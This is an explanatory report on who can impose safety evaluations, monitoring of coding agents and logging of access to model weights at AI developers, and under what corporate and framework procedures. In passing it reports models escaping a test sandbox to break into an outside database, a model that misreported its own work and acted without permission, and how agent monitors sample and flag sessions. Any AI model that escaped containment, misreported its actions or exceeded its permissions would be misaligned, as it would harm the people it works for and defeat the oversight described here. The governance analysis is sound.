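# Who can impose mandatory safety evaluations and monitoring inside AI developers, and what procedure they must follow

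## Three safety measures and the people who might have a say in them

AI developers are companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They run safety evaluations, which test what a model can do, what it tends to do, or whether its safeguards work, and they use the results to decide on training, internal use and release. They also use agent monitoring, which tracks what AI agents do inside the company, and staff monitoring, which tracks what employees do, such as accessing model weights. Agents are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools, for instance by editing files or running commands. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it.

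Who may order each of these measures, and whether that person must first inform employees, consult them or get their agreement, depends on company law, employment law, the developer's own rules and the country where the staff work. It also depends on the measure, because testing a model raises different questions from logging an employee's file access, even if the same executive orders both.

Until recently, the public commitments were mostly about models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve companies with published safety frameworks. These frameworks are policies on which risks the company tests for, what safeguards follow and who decides. Nine of the twelve set out when evaluations take place, typically during training, before deployment and after it. Eleven promise to protect model weights.

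In 2026, AI developers extended monitoring to their own internal use of models. That July, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into a database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools (Transformer, *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes the rules that followed. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release, and the company monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. Anthropic also had incidents that summer and responded partly by extending its monitoring to most internal use of agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

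Much of the activity these systems record is employees' work. At OpenAI, 98% of employees now use the company's Codex agents (Constantin, *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, 2026), and they are not only programmers. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role drew 13 times more monthly output from Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 than in November 2025. At a company like that, a system that monitors agents also records most employees' working days.

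### Measures A, B and C

Three example measures make the legal answers comparable. Each is a simplified form of something that at least one developer already does.

Measure A is a compulsory test before release. Management bars any new model from reaching customers until a team has tested it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour and a designated person or committee has reviewed the results. Such a test can lead a company to drop a product. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of how OpenAI abandoned the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026, after its researchers raised concerns in internal testing. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

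Measure B is a monitor on coding agents. An AI model reads employees' sessions with these agents, looks for signs that an agent is exceeding its task or evading a restriction, and passes suspicious sessions to a human reviewer. The argument for it is that the agents can have broad access. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI's staff can give a model in internal use access to the internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure.

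Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gives figures for its own monitor. For more than 90% of employees, the monitor ran on at least a tenth of the code edits and commands their agents produced. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model filtered out common false alarms, a third summarized the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. A person therefore reads very little of the large amount of agent work that software checks. It is debatable how much this should reassure employees, since they do not choose which transcripts the researcher reads in full.

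Measure C logs staff access to model weights, recording which employee opened or copied what and when, and alerts the security team to unusual patterns. Anthropic described central logging with automatic detection of anomalies, and a rule that a second employee must approve any request for access to the weights. OpenAI has cut standing privileges (access that an account holds permanently, without a fresh request) and is improving its collection and monitoring of security logs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Measure C addresses an old worry in security work, the malicious insider. Transformer gives the example of an insider who gets an AI model to hand over its own weights to a foreign government.

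Staff controls of this sort predate the incidents of 2026. NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices* reported that in spring 2025 Anthropic announced several clearance levels for employees, permissions tied to each role, and training on insider risk.

For an employment lawyer, the three measures differ in how much information each requires about individual people. Measure A requires none, so it mainly concerns the product. It can still disrupt jobs, because somebody has to run the tests and a bad result can undo months of a team's work. Safety priorities can also change what people work on. In 2026 Anthropic redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set strict criteria for each team to meet before it returned to its earlier work. But an employee who objects to any of this is objecting to the company's priorities or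 to a change of duties, not to being watched.

Measure C mainly concerns the worker. An alert that someone is copying the weights is of little use unless the security team can tell whose account is being used. Anthropic designed its security monitoring to catch outside attackers and malicious insiders, and mentions only as a possible added benefit that it may also restrain a misbehaving model.

Measure B targets the agent but also affects the employee, because judging whether an agent exceeded its instructions requires reading what the employee typed. OpenAI's monitor sees the user's messages along with the agent's reasoning and actions, as Tarre reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), though only sessions that look problematic reach a human. Session records can also serve other purposes. El Destape's *Alerta de privacidad en el trabajo* describes a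 feature that Anthropic sells to business customers, which summarises a sample of employees' sessions so that managers can see what the company's AI spending buys. The feature is off by default, can replace names with the word "user", and logs each time an authorised manager reveals a name. Anthropic warns customers against using the reports to judge individuals or make employment decisions. Although the product is not a safety monitor, it shows that settings can determine whether a company is checking on the agent or the employee. The terms on which a company adopts measure B (who reads the logs, for how long, and for what purposes) may therefore matter as much as the decision to adopt it.

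### Who the actors are

The board of directors appoints the chief executive, supervises the business and can set up its own committees. The chief executive runs the company day to day. Most orders to employees come from the chief executive or from managers using powers the chief executive has delegated to them.

"Safety committee" can mean an internal group that reviews test results and advises management, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, or a committee of directors that oversees management's decisions, such as the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

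Safety staff design the tests, run them and read the alerts. As employees, they are also subject to measures B and C, often more heavily than others because they work closely with unreleased models. Other employees build products, sell them, or manage the offices and accounts. Measure A usually affects them indirectly, while measure B directly affects anyone who uses an agent.

A trade union is an organisation that workers join. It negotiates with the employer on their behalf if the employer recognises it or is legally required to. A works council is a body that the employees of a workplace elect, whether or not they belong to a union. In some European countries, it has statutory rights over workplace monitoring.

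Outside evaluators examine a developer's models or safeguards. They can inform a decision but cannot order one, and they depend on the developer for access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. The companies had no right to approve the final publication, but they could remove non-public information about themselves, and any of them could have left partway through without the public finding out. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected some of its judgements.

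In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four such assessors for a first phase of work inside the company. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

A regulator is a public body that enforces a statute. It influences a company's procedures well before any investigation, because developers write them with the law in mind. For example, in May OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

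### How much say employees have

The law and company practice allow employees anything from no part in a decision to a power to block it. The steps of this ladder are easiest to see with measure B, the monitor on coding agents:

- None. Management takes a unilateral decision and switches the monitor on, without consulting anyone or obtaining anyone's agreement. Employees may find out later, or never.
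- Notice. Employees receive an email which explains that a program will read their agent sessions from Monday. Nobody asks what they think.
- Consultation. Management must inform employees or their representatives and hear them before it decides. A works council objects that the monitor reads employees' own messages; management considers the point and may go ahead anyway.
- Co-determination or bargaining. Under co-determination the monitor stays off until the employees' representatives consent or a ruling replaces their consent. In collective bargaining, a recognised union and the employer negotiate over terms of employment, and the union might accept the monitor in return for a clause that keeps its findings out of disciplinary hearings.

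Co-determination and bargaining share the top step because both require management to seek agreement, but they are not equally strong. In some countries, an employer may impose its own terms if talks with a union fail.

Notice can also vary in detail. Anthropic publicly disclosed that two people must approve access to its model weights, but withheld some details on grounds of public safety. An employer can reasonably justify doing the same for measure C, because a full account of what triggers an alert would help the person the alert is meant to catch. The justification is weaker for measure B, which mainly targets software.

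An individual opt-out does not belong on this ladder, though people sometimes mistake it for consent. A fairly small minority of Anthropic's employees had opted out of the agent monitor in February 2026. As an example of why, the company said that some of them used agents on user data that needed more privacy protection than the monitor could yet provide. Such an exception protects users but gives employees as a group no say in whether the monitor should exist.

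### Three senses of legitimacy

People who call a safety measure legitimate may mean that it is legally valid because the person who ordered it had the authority and the company took any steps the law requires. They may mean that the company adopted it fairly, which depends on whether those affected learned the reasons, could object and got an answer, and whether the rule binds executives as well as junior engineers. Or they may mean that the people bound by it accept it and follow it without looking for ways around it.

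Legal validity, consultation and employee support do not always go together. A monitor that a chief executive introduces overnight may be legally valid in one country and still make employees feel ambushed. Employees may welcome a monitor that is legally void because the company never consulted the works council. Even a long and open consultation can produce a rule that half the staff resent.

Acceptance matters for safety as well as morale, because employees who distrust a monitor may move their work to places it does not reach. There is little direct evidence on this from AI developers. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's customers. TechRadar's *Anthropic says leaders pushing AI can make workers feel watched* reports that the company's researchers held 66 interviews at 58 organisations that use Claude, and linked automation imposed from above to job insecurity, fear of surveillance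 and resistance from the experts whose help the project needed. Those organisations were automating office work, not guarding against a dangerous model, and the interviews excluded all customers that had stopped using Claude. The finding makes it plausible, though far from proven, that how measure B is introduced affects whether employees accept it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A statute sets out what an employer may do, what it must do first and what happens if it does not, but it doesn't show whether anyone complies. Founding documents, such as a company's charter, set out the powers of directors and owners in the same way.

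All twelve safety frameworks in METR's survey contain some commitment on accountability, but all twelve also provide for their own revision, so a commitment lasts only as long as the company chooses to keep it in the framework. The survey covers what companies promised in writing, and checking whether they kept those promises requires looking at individual cases.

A case can show what happened at one company at one time. It can also show that something is possible, such as a chief executive overruling a committee or employees getting a decision changed. But it is a poor guide to how often such things happen. Most cases become public because something went wrong, somebody leaked or the company saw an advantage in publishing, while a quiet consultation that worked would leave little trace.

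Studies of monitoring and employee voice are better at showing how often something happens and what effect it has, because they compare many workers or workplaces and can show what tends to follow when a rule is introduced in a particular way. Most of them come from call centres, hospitals, factories and ordinary offices. It is a matter of judgement whether their results apply to a few thousand highly paid researchers who can find another job within a week and who may believe that the technology they are building is dangerous.

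## Who holds authority at the top: company law and founding documents

OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, are all Delaware corporations, so the same default rule determines who may order a safety measure at each. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, the board of directors manages the company or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Boards delegate most of that power to officers, especially the chief executive. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few large matters such as mergers, but they cannot give the board orders about ordinary business. Employees have no say in these votes unless they own shares.

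Courts also give directors considerable room for error under the business judgment rule, which presumes that they decided on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A shareholder who wants a judge to second-guess a decision must first rebut that presumption, for instance by showing that most of the directors stood to gain personally. The rule would protect a board that held back a profitable model for six more months of testing, as well as one that listened to its experts and decided that three weeks was enough.

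Under company law, management can order measure A (the compulsory test before release), measure B (the monitor on coding agents) and measure C (the log of access to model weights) without any employee's consent. The chief executive can order them by email. Company law treats all three alike because it does not distinguish between testing a product and monitoring the people who build it. Any duty to ask employees first must come from employment law, privacy law or a contract.

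### Whether directors must order evaluations

The business judgment rule protects a board's decisions, but it gives much less protection to a board that never looked at a problem. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, which concerned a health-care company accused of paying doctors for referrals, the Delaware judge William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that reports legal violations to them. The Delaware Supreme Court later said directors can breach this duty of oversight by failing to set up any reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it. Either way, a plaintiff must prove bad faith, which is far more than carelessness, and Allen thought the claim was possibly the hardest to win in company law.

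*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made suing directors for failed oversight look less hopeless. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, managers had received repeated positive tests for the bacteria, but the board had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time to discuss the subject, and did not require managers to report such results. Blue Bell answered that it complied with food regulations and that managers dealt with safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream, so the board itself had to make an effort to monitor it.

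Boeing shareholders used the same reasoning after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. They alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that directors had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed the claim to go forward, and the case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. In 2023, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the same court held that officers also owe a duty of oversight, usually limited to their own area, and must report serious warning signs upward. A head of security at an AI developer who learned that someone was copying model weights and told nobody could therefore face a claim personally. The claim against the McDonald's directors failed because they had responded to the warnings they received.

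*Caremark* might push an AI developer's board to make sure that somebody tests the models and tells it the results, but it would be a poor basis for forcing the board to adopt measure A's bar on release. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic warned in a securities filing that the technology could kill up to 8 billion people, so the company's directors could hardly argue that model safety is a side issue. But the duty is narrow. It obliges directors to have a working system of reports, and a board that hears evaluation results every month and then approves a risky release has made a business judgment.

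Food and aircraft are heavily regulated, and Delaware judges have been reluctant to extend the duty of oversight to business risks where no statute is at stake. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach its customers, partly because the directors had not let the company violate any law. AI safety statutes strengthen the argument for applying the duty to AI developers because they create legal obligations that a developer could violate. Incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, also strengthen it. Directors who did nothing about agent monitoring after such a warning would be more exposed to liability than directors who had never had one.

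Even then, the people most worried about a dangerous model, such as engineers without shares or members of the public, couldn't bring the case. The duty is owed to the company, and a shareholder who sues normally has to do so on the company's behalf, over harm to the company.

### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

Section 141(a) lets a charter change the default, and OpenAI has done so extensively. Since October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled the public benefit corporation that runs the business. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. Those people include employees, but directors owe them no enforceable duty on that basis.

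KPBS (2025) reported that the OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of OpenAI at the time of the restructuring, a stake worth $130 billion, and that Microsoft, employees and other investors held the rest. A special class of stock gives the Foundation sole power to appoint the corporation's directors, so employees who own shares in OpenAI have no vote on who sits on its board.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee began with less power. OpenAI created it in May 2024, weeks after effectively disbanding its team on long-term risks, and gave it 90 days to review safeguards and report. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Creates Oversight Board Featuring Sam Altman After Dissolving Safety Team* (2024) reported that its members were three directors and six employees, one of them the chief executive, Sam Altman. That September, according to SD Times, OpenAI made it an independent board committee under Zico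 Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, with the power to delay a release until the company had addressed its concerns. The other members OpenAI named were a retired general, a former general counsel and the head of another technology company, and none of the employees remained on the committee.

At that stage the committee's powers rested on a board resolution, which the board could have withdrawn. Those powers became firmer in October 2025, because OpenAI wanted the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object to its restructuring. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's supervises charitable assets held in the state. The terms appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and,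 in more detail, in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

Under these terms, the committee may require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The corporation and the Foundation must also sign a contract that gives the committee an effective approval right over the corporation's actions on safety and security. In early 2024, a Delaware court cast doubt on contracts of this general type because they take decisions away from the board, but the legislature authorised them later that year. The committee's chair cannot sit on the corporation's board, but he may attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

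Under another term of OpenAI's corporate charter, the board may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when it decides safety and security issues. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most work) benefits all of humanity. A director of an ordinary company could vote against a further month of evaluations because a rival was about to launch, but an OpenAI director who did so to protect revenue would breach the charter.

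These promises are harder to drop than those in a safety framework, which a developer can revise on its own. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. However, OpenAI only has to notify California in advance if it materially changes the committee's authority, and the state cannot veto the change.

Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He also said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that criticised the restructuring, reports the testimony and counts it in OpenAI's favour, but notes that the dates and reasons are not public.

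So at OpenAI, a committee that can overrule the chief executive can order measure A. It is less certain whether the committee could also order measure B or C. It oversees safety and security practices in "model development and deployment", which sounds broad enough to cover a monitor on internal agents or a log of access to weights. But Not For Private Gain points out that by September 2026 OpenAI had published neither the contract nor its own interpretation of "safety and security". The power to halt releases would have been little use in the July incident, because the models escaped during internal testing. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier containment failures.

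### Anthropic's Trust after the public offering

Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, but it adds a body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, that chooses directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that in the original design, the trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, that lets them elect more directors over time. Directors chosen by the Trust became a majority of the board in April 2026, when the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, according to an Anthropic announcement that Kingston quotes in an online discussion of the Trust's influence.

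Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and its securities filings describe a new division of votes. The Trust keeps one Class T share, which gives it the power to elect and remove the majority of the board. The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC, hold another special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, does not control it alone. Outside investors hold the remaining votes.

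The Trust appoints directors and gives advice, but it does not run the company or set its strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes that the Trust cannot fire the CEO directly. If the trustees thought that Anthropic tested its models too lightly before release, they could tell the board. If the board disagreed, they could replace the Class T directors, and the new majority could then order stricter tests or dismiss Amodei. However, those directors would owe their duties to the company and would have to use their own judgment, so they might not do what the trustees wanted.

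The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members when Anthropic filed were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Employees other than the founders have their own share class, Class E, which lets them vote only on limited matters.

### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014 and merged it with the Google Brain team in 2023. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more legal independence and did not get it. The lab has no foundation or trust above it. Its head answers to Google's management, which answers to Alphabet's board. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of shareholder votes through shares that carry ten votes each.

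Alphabet is an ordinary corporation, so its directors need to connect safety spending with the company's long-term value, which the business judgment rule makes easy. A *Caremark* claim might be harder to bring against them than against Anthropic's board, because a company that earns much of its money from advertising can argue that the safety of one model is less central to its business than food safety was to Blue Bell's. Under British law, the directors of the lab's London company must also have regard to employees' interests when deciding what is best for the company, but they don't have to consult employees.

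### How independent the overseers are

Critics of OpenAI's arrangement say that the overseers are largely the same people they are meant to oversee. Apart from Kolter, every director of the Foundation also sat on the corporation's board in September 2026. OpenAI had promised to add a second director by late October who would serve only the nonprofit, and Not For Private Gain found that it had not yet named one. The group also found no sign that the committee, whose members are part-time, had its own staff. A year earlier, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen had called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter has since testified to two formal delays, which weakens that argument but doesn't settle it.

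When OpenAI restructured, it did not answer questions about safeguards for the Foundation's independence, according to KPBS, so the safeguards have to be inferred from the terms it accepted. Those terms require a committee chair with no seat on the corporation's board, a majority of independent directors, and yearly training for those who serve on both boards about their duty to the mission. The requirement for a majority of independent directors is weaker than it appears, because the corporation's board decides who counts as independent. Two directors who joined in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

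Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company, so that they can weigh the public's interests alongside the shareholders'. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, but the trustees elect their own successors.

Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that this kind of independence is itself the danger. They object that both companies let "self-appointed" guardians override the investors who provide all the funding. Their warning draws on Unilever's purchase of Ben & Jerry's in 2000, when Unilever accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to stop sales through the Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions in market value, gave the licensee permanent rights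 the next year, and later spun off its ice cream business. Fried sees the same pattern in the OpenAI board's brief removal of Altman in 2023, after which the safety-minded directors left the board.

Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could terminate Anthropic's Trust. Fried prefers Anthropic's design because of this power, and Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, quotes him as saying that it makes the trustees careful. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, took the same power as a sign that the Trust could do nothing shareholders disliked. Both are right that it gives trustees a reason to avoid upsetting investors, but they differ on whether reckless or timid trustees are the greater worry. The listing may have shifted the balance towards the founders. If their special share counts in a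 vote to end the Trust as it does in other votes, outside investors can no longer reach a supermajority without them.

The Ben & Jerry's precedent is less worrying for an evaluation that delays a product by only a few weeks. Kolter's committee delayed models without a revolt. A halt that cost investors a great deal of money would be a harder case, and neither company's guardians are publicly known to have ordered one.

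### Employees on the board

In all of these arrangements, founders, trustees, investors or other directors choose the overseers, but German law gives employees a share of that choice. Large German companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints, monitors and can dismiss the managers. In a company with more than 500 employees in Germany, employees generally elect a third of the supervisory board. Above 2,000, they elect half, although the chair, who in practice comes from the shareholders' side, has a second vote to break a tie.

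This board-level co-determination differs from a works council's right to withhold agreement to some kinds of monitoring. Employee members of a supervisory board could question managers about measure A, see the reports that go to the board, and vote on who runs the company and on any transaction that needs the board's approval. But they would be a minority, or half of a board that the other half can outvote, and ordinary management decisions would not come to them. A German chief executive could order a release test without their consent, much as an American one can.

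These rules do not cover any of the leading developers at the level where they decide what to train and release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and xAI are all under American control, and the German statutes do not apply to a foreign parent's board. A German subsidiary with enough staff could need its own supervisory board, but that board would oversee the subsidiary's managers and have no say over a model built in San Francisco or London. Delaware law would allow a developer to write employee board seats into its charter voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their charters to give people they trusted with the mission unusual powers over the board, but neither has reserved a seat for its staff to fill.

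## Who decides under the developers' own safety frameworks

Company law leaves the choice of safety measures to the board and the executives it appoints, and the developers describe in their safety frameworks how they intend to make that choice. A framework can require steps between a test and a release, or require a chief executive to share a decision, but it is mostly a company's promise about its own conduct. When the frameworks discussed here name who decides on an ordinary release, they name a senior executive or an internal body run by senior people. Employees cannot block a decision at any of these companies, but they can often read test results and report breaches, and at Anthropic they can criticise the company's risk assessment before executives approve it.

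### OpenAI: a committee advises and the chief executive decides

OpenAI has two overlapping safety frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's own rules for three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers OpenAI's legal obligations in California and the European Union, and refers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who approves a release. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so the April 2025 procedure described below may change.

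If OpenAI wants to sell a new model that might be able to break into well-defended computer systems, staff first run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a risk threshold or ask for further investigation, for example by outside experts who try to get dangerous help from the model.

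If the model has crossed OpenAI's High threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm and the protection against each. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence that the safeguards work, or recommends stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership can approve or reject it and can accept whatever risk remains. Leadership can also decide without the group, so that the group cannot "filibuster". It appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who decides when members disagree. A chief executive could therefore reject the group's advice and replace its members when their terms end.

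Under the framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The framework's wording predates the October 2025 agreements that strengthened the committee, so it understates the committee's present power. It does not require leadership to wait for the committee before releasing a model. Oversight is much harder when the overseer learns of a release afterwards, especially if customers already depend on the product.

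A higher threshold, Critical, applies to development as well as release. OpenAI is supposed to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards for it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach that threshold. The model qualified because it can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step.

Under the rules OpenAI published in November, the Safety Advisory Group may review the safety determination made at each stage, and the Foundation's committee oversees these determinations. The group's review is optional, which makes it a weaker safeguard than a mandatory review.

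The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from an advocacy group, urged OpenAI to remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. That would make the group's advice binding, but it would add less independence than it seems to, because the members are company leaders whom the chief executive selects. The group's veto would be more independent if someone else, such as the board's committee, appointed them.

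European law has also given an oversight role to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that is the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the European Union. They oversee the models' systemic risks "for EU purposes" and receive important changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, which gives them no express power to stop a release. As directors of the legal provider, they could presumably refuse to offer a model in the EU, but OpenAI could still train it in California and sell it elsewhere.

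As with a release, the Safety Advisory Group recommends changes to the Preparedness Framework and leadership decides. For the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI lists who may propose an update: the Safety Advisory Group, executive leadership and several named officers, including the general counsel and the chief information security officer. The legal department runs the update process, and important changes go to the Foundation's committee and the Irish board for oversight. Ordinary employees are not on the list, but they may ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, though OpenAI can withhold highly sensitive information.

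### Anthropic: two executives, and sometimes the Board and the Trust

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, is organised around Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers every Anthropic model on the market and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier reports considered.

Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report. The company then asks for internal feedback, and usually for comments from trusted outsiders. The draft and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who jointly decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop or release models can proceed. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

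The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The job includes approving decisions to develop or deploy models, checking that major contracts fit the policy, making sure the work has enough resources, and interpreting the policy where it is unclear. The first two people to hold the post, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, both co-founded Anthropic.

Joint approval suggests that either executive can stop a plan by refusing to sign, but the policy has no rule for a disagreement between them. It also does not specify who appoints the officer or who can remove them. If the chief executive can replace the officer at will, the officer is a weak check on the chief executive, though an officer who is a co-founder with a vote on Anthropic's special founders' share may be a stronger one.

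The Board and the Trust must also approve a Risk Report if a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already create much of it. For example, Anthropic might conclude that its new model could help someone build a biological weapon, but that holding it back would achieve little because a rival sells something similar. Almost any developer in a race can argue this way, which is a good reason to require approval from people who don't run the company day to day. But management writes the report, and the policy doesn't give the Board or the Trust the job of deciding whether the argument played a major role.

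For other Risk Reports, the Trust learns of the decision after the executives make it. The Trust can still ask for an external review, and since April 2026 Anthropic has needed the Trust's approval for its choice of external reviewers. External review is mandatory if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important.

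Anthropic also doesn't have to complete a Risk Report before deploying each model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. For a much riskier model in internal use, it must publish within 30 days of determining that the model poses those risks, and the next Risk Report covers how it decided to deploy the model. At Anthropic, measure A, the bar on release until someone has reviewed the tests, therefore depends mainly on the Responsible Scaling Officer's duty to approve deployments, while the reports add a broader but slower check.

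#### What Anthropic's employees can do

Anthropic's internal feedback step is the closest thing to consultation in any of these frameworks. Anthropic asks colleagues to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The directors and trustees receive this feedback with the report, so they see a researcher's objection even if both executives reject it. However, the policy doesn't define who is asked for feedback, and the executives don't have to reply. The step also doesn't include asking the people affected by a measure whether they think it is fair.

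Anthropic used to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Since July 2026 it has promised to share them with at least 200 employees, while other cleared staff receive a version with minimal redactions. The company said some information was too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing workforce. That security concern is reasonable, but the change reduces the number of employees who can compare the full report with the public one, and Anthropic relies on those employees to raise concerns if the public version hides too much.

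About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer does not assess outcomes, so they might confirm that the company collected feedback on a Risk Report without judging whether the executives were right to dismiss it.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose all changes to the policy, minor or major, and the Board approves them after consulting the Trust. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with one that separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, and it now promises to delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead.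 It argued that a pause by one careful developer could let less careful ones set the pace. Anthropic could drop its original commitment to pause without the consent of the Trust or its employees.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Under the February 2025 version, a model that had reached a critical capability level could go on general release only after the "appropriate corporate governance body" found its safety case adequate. The framework did not specify which body that was. For plans covering models nearing such a level, it gave three examples of bodies that might approve them: the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Outsiders can learn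 that senior people review the safety case, but not which council has the final say over a given model or what happens if two councils disagree.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended safety-case review to some large-scale internal uses of models that could speed up AI research. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute credited the company with adding manipulation and misalignment to the risks its safety framework covers.

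Meta's 2025 framework gave the decision to an unnamed "leadership team", which could approve a model, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. Under Microsoft's 2025 framework, the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, made the final decision, and the company's Chief Responsible AI Officer reviewed any changes to the framework. xAI's August 2025 risk framework provided for "risk owners", employees responsible for reducing particular risks, but did not identify who approved a release.

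The table shows who decides under each of the six frameworks. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI describe their frameworks as they stood in 2025.

| Developer | Who runs the tests | Who reviews them | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who changes the framework | What staff can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
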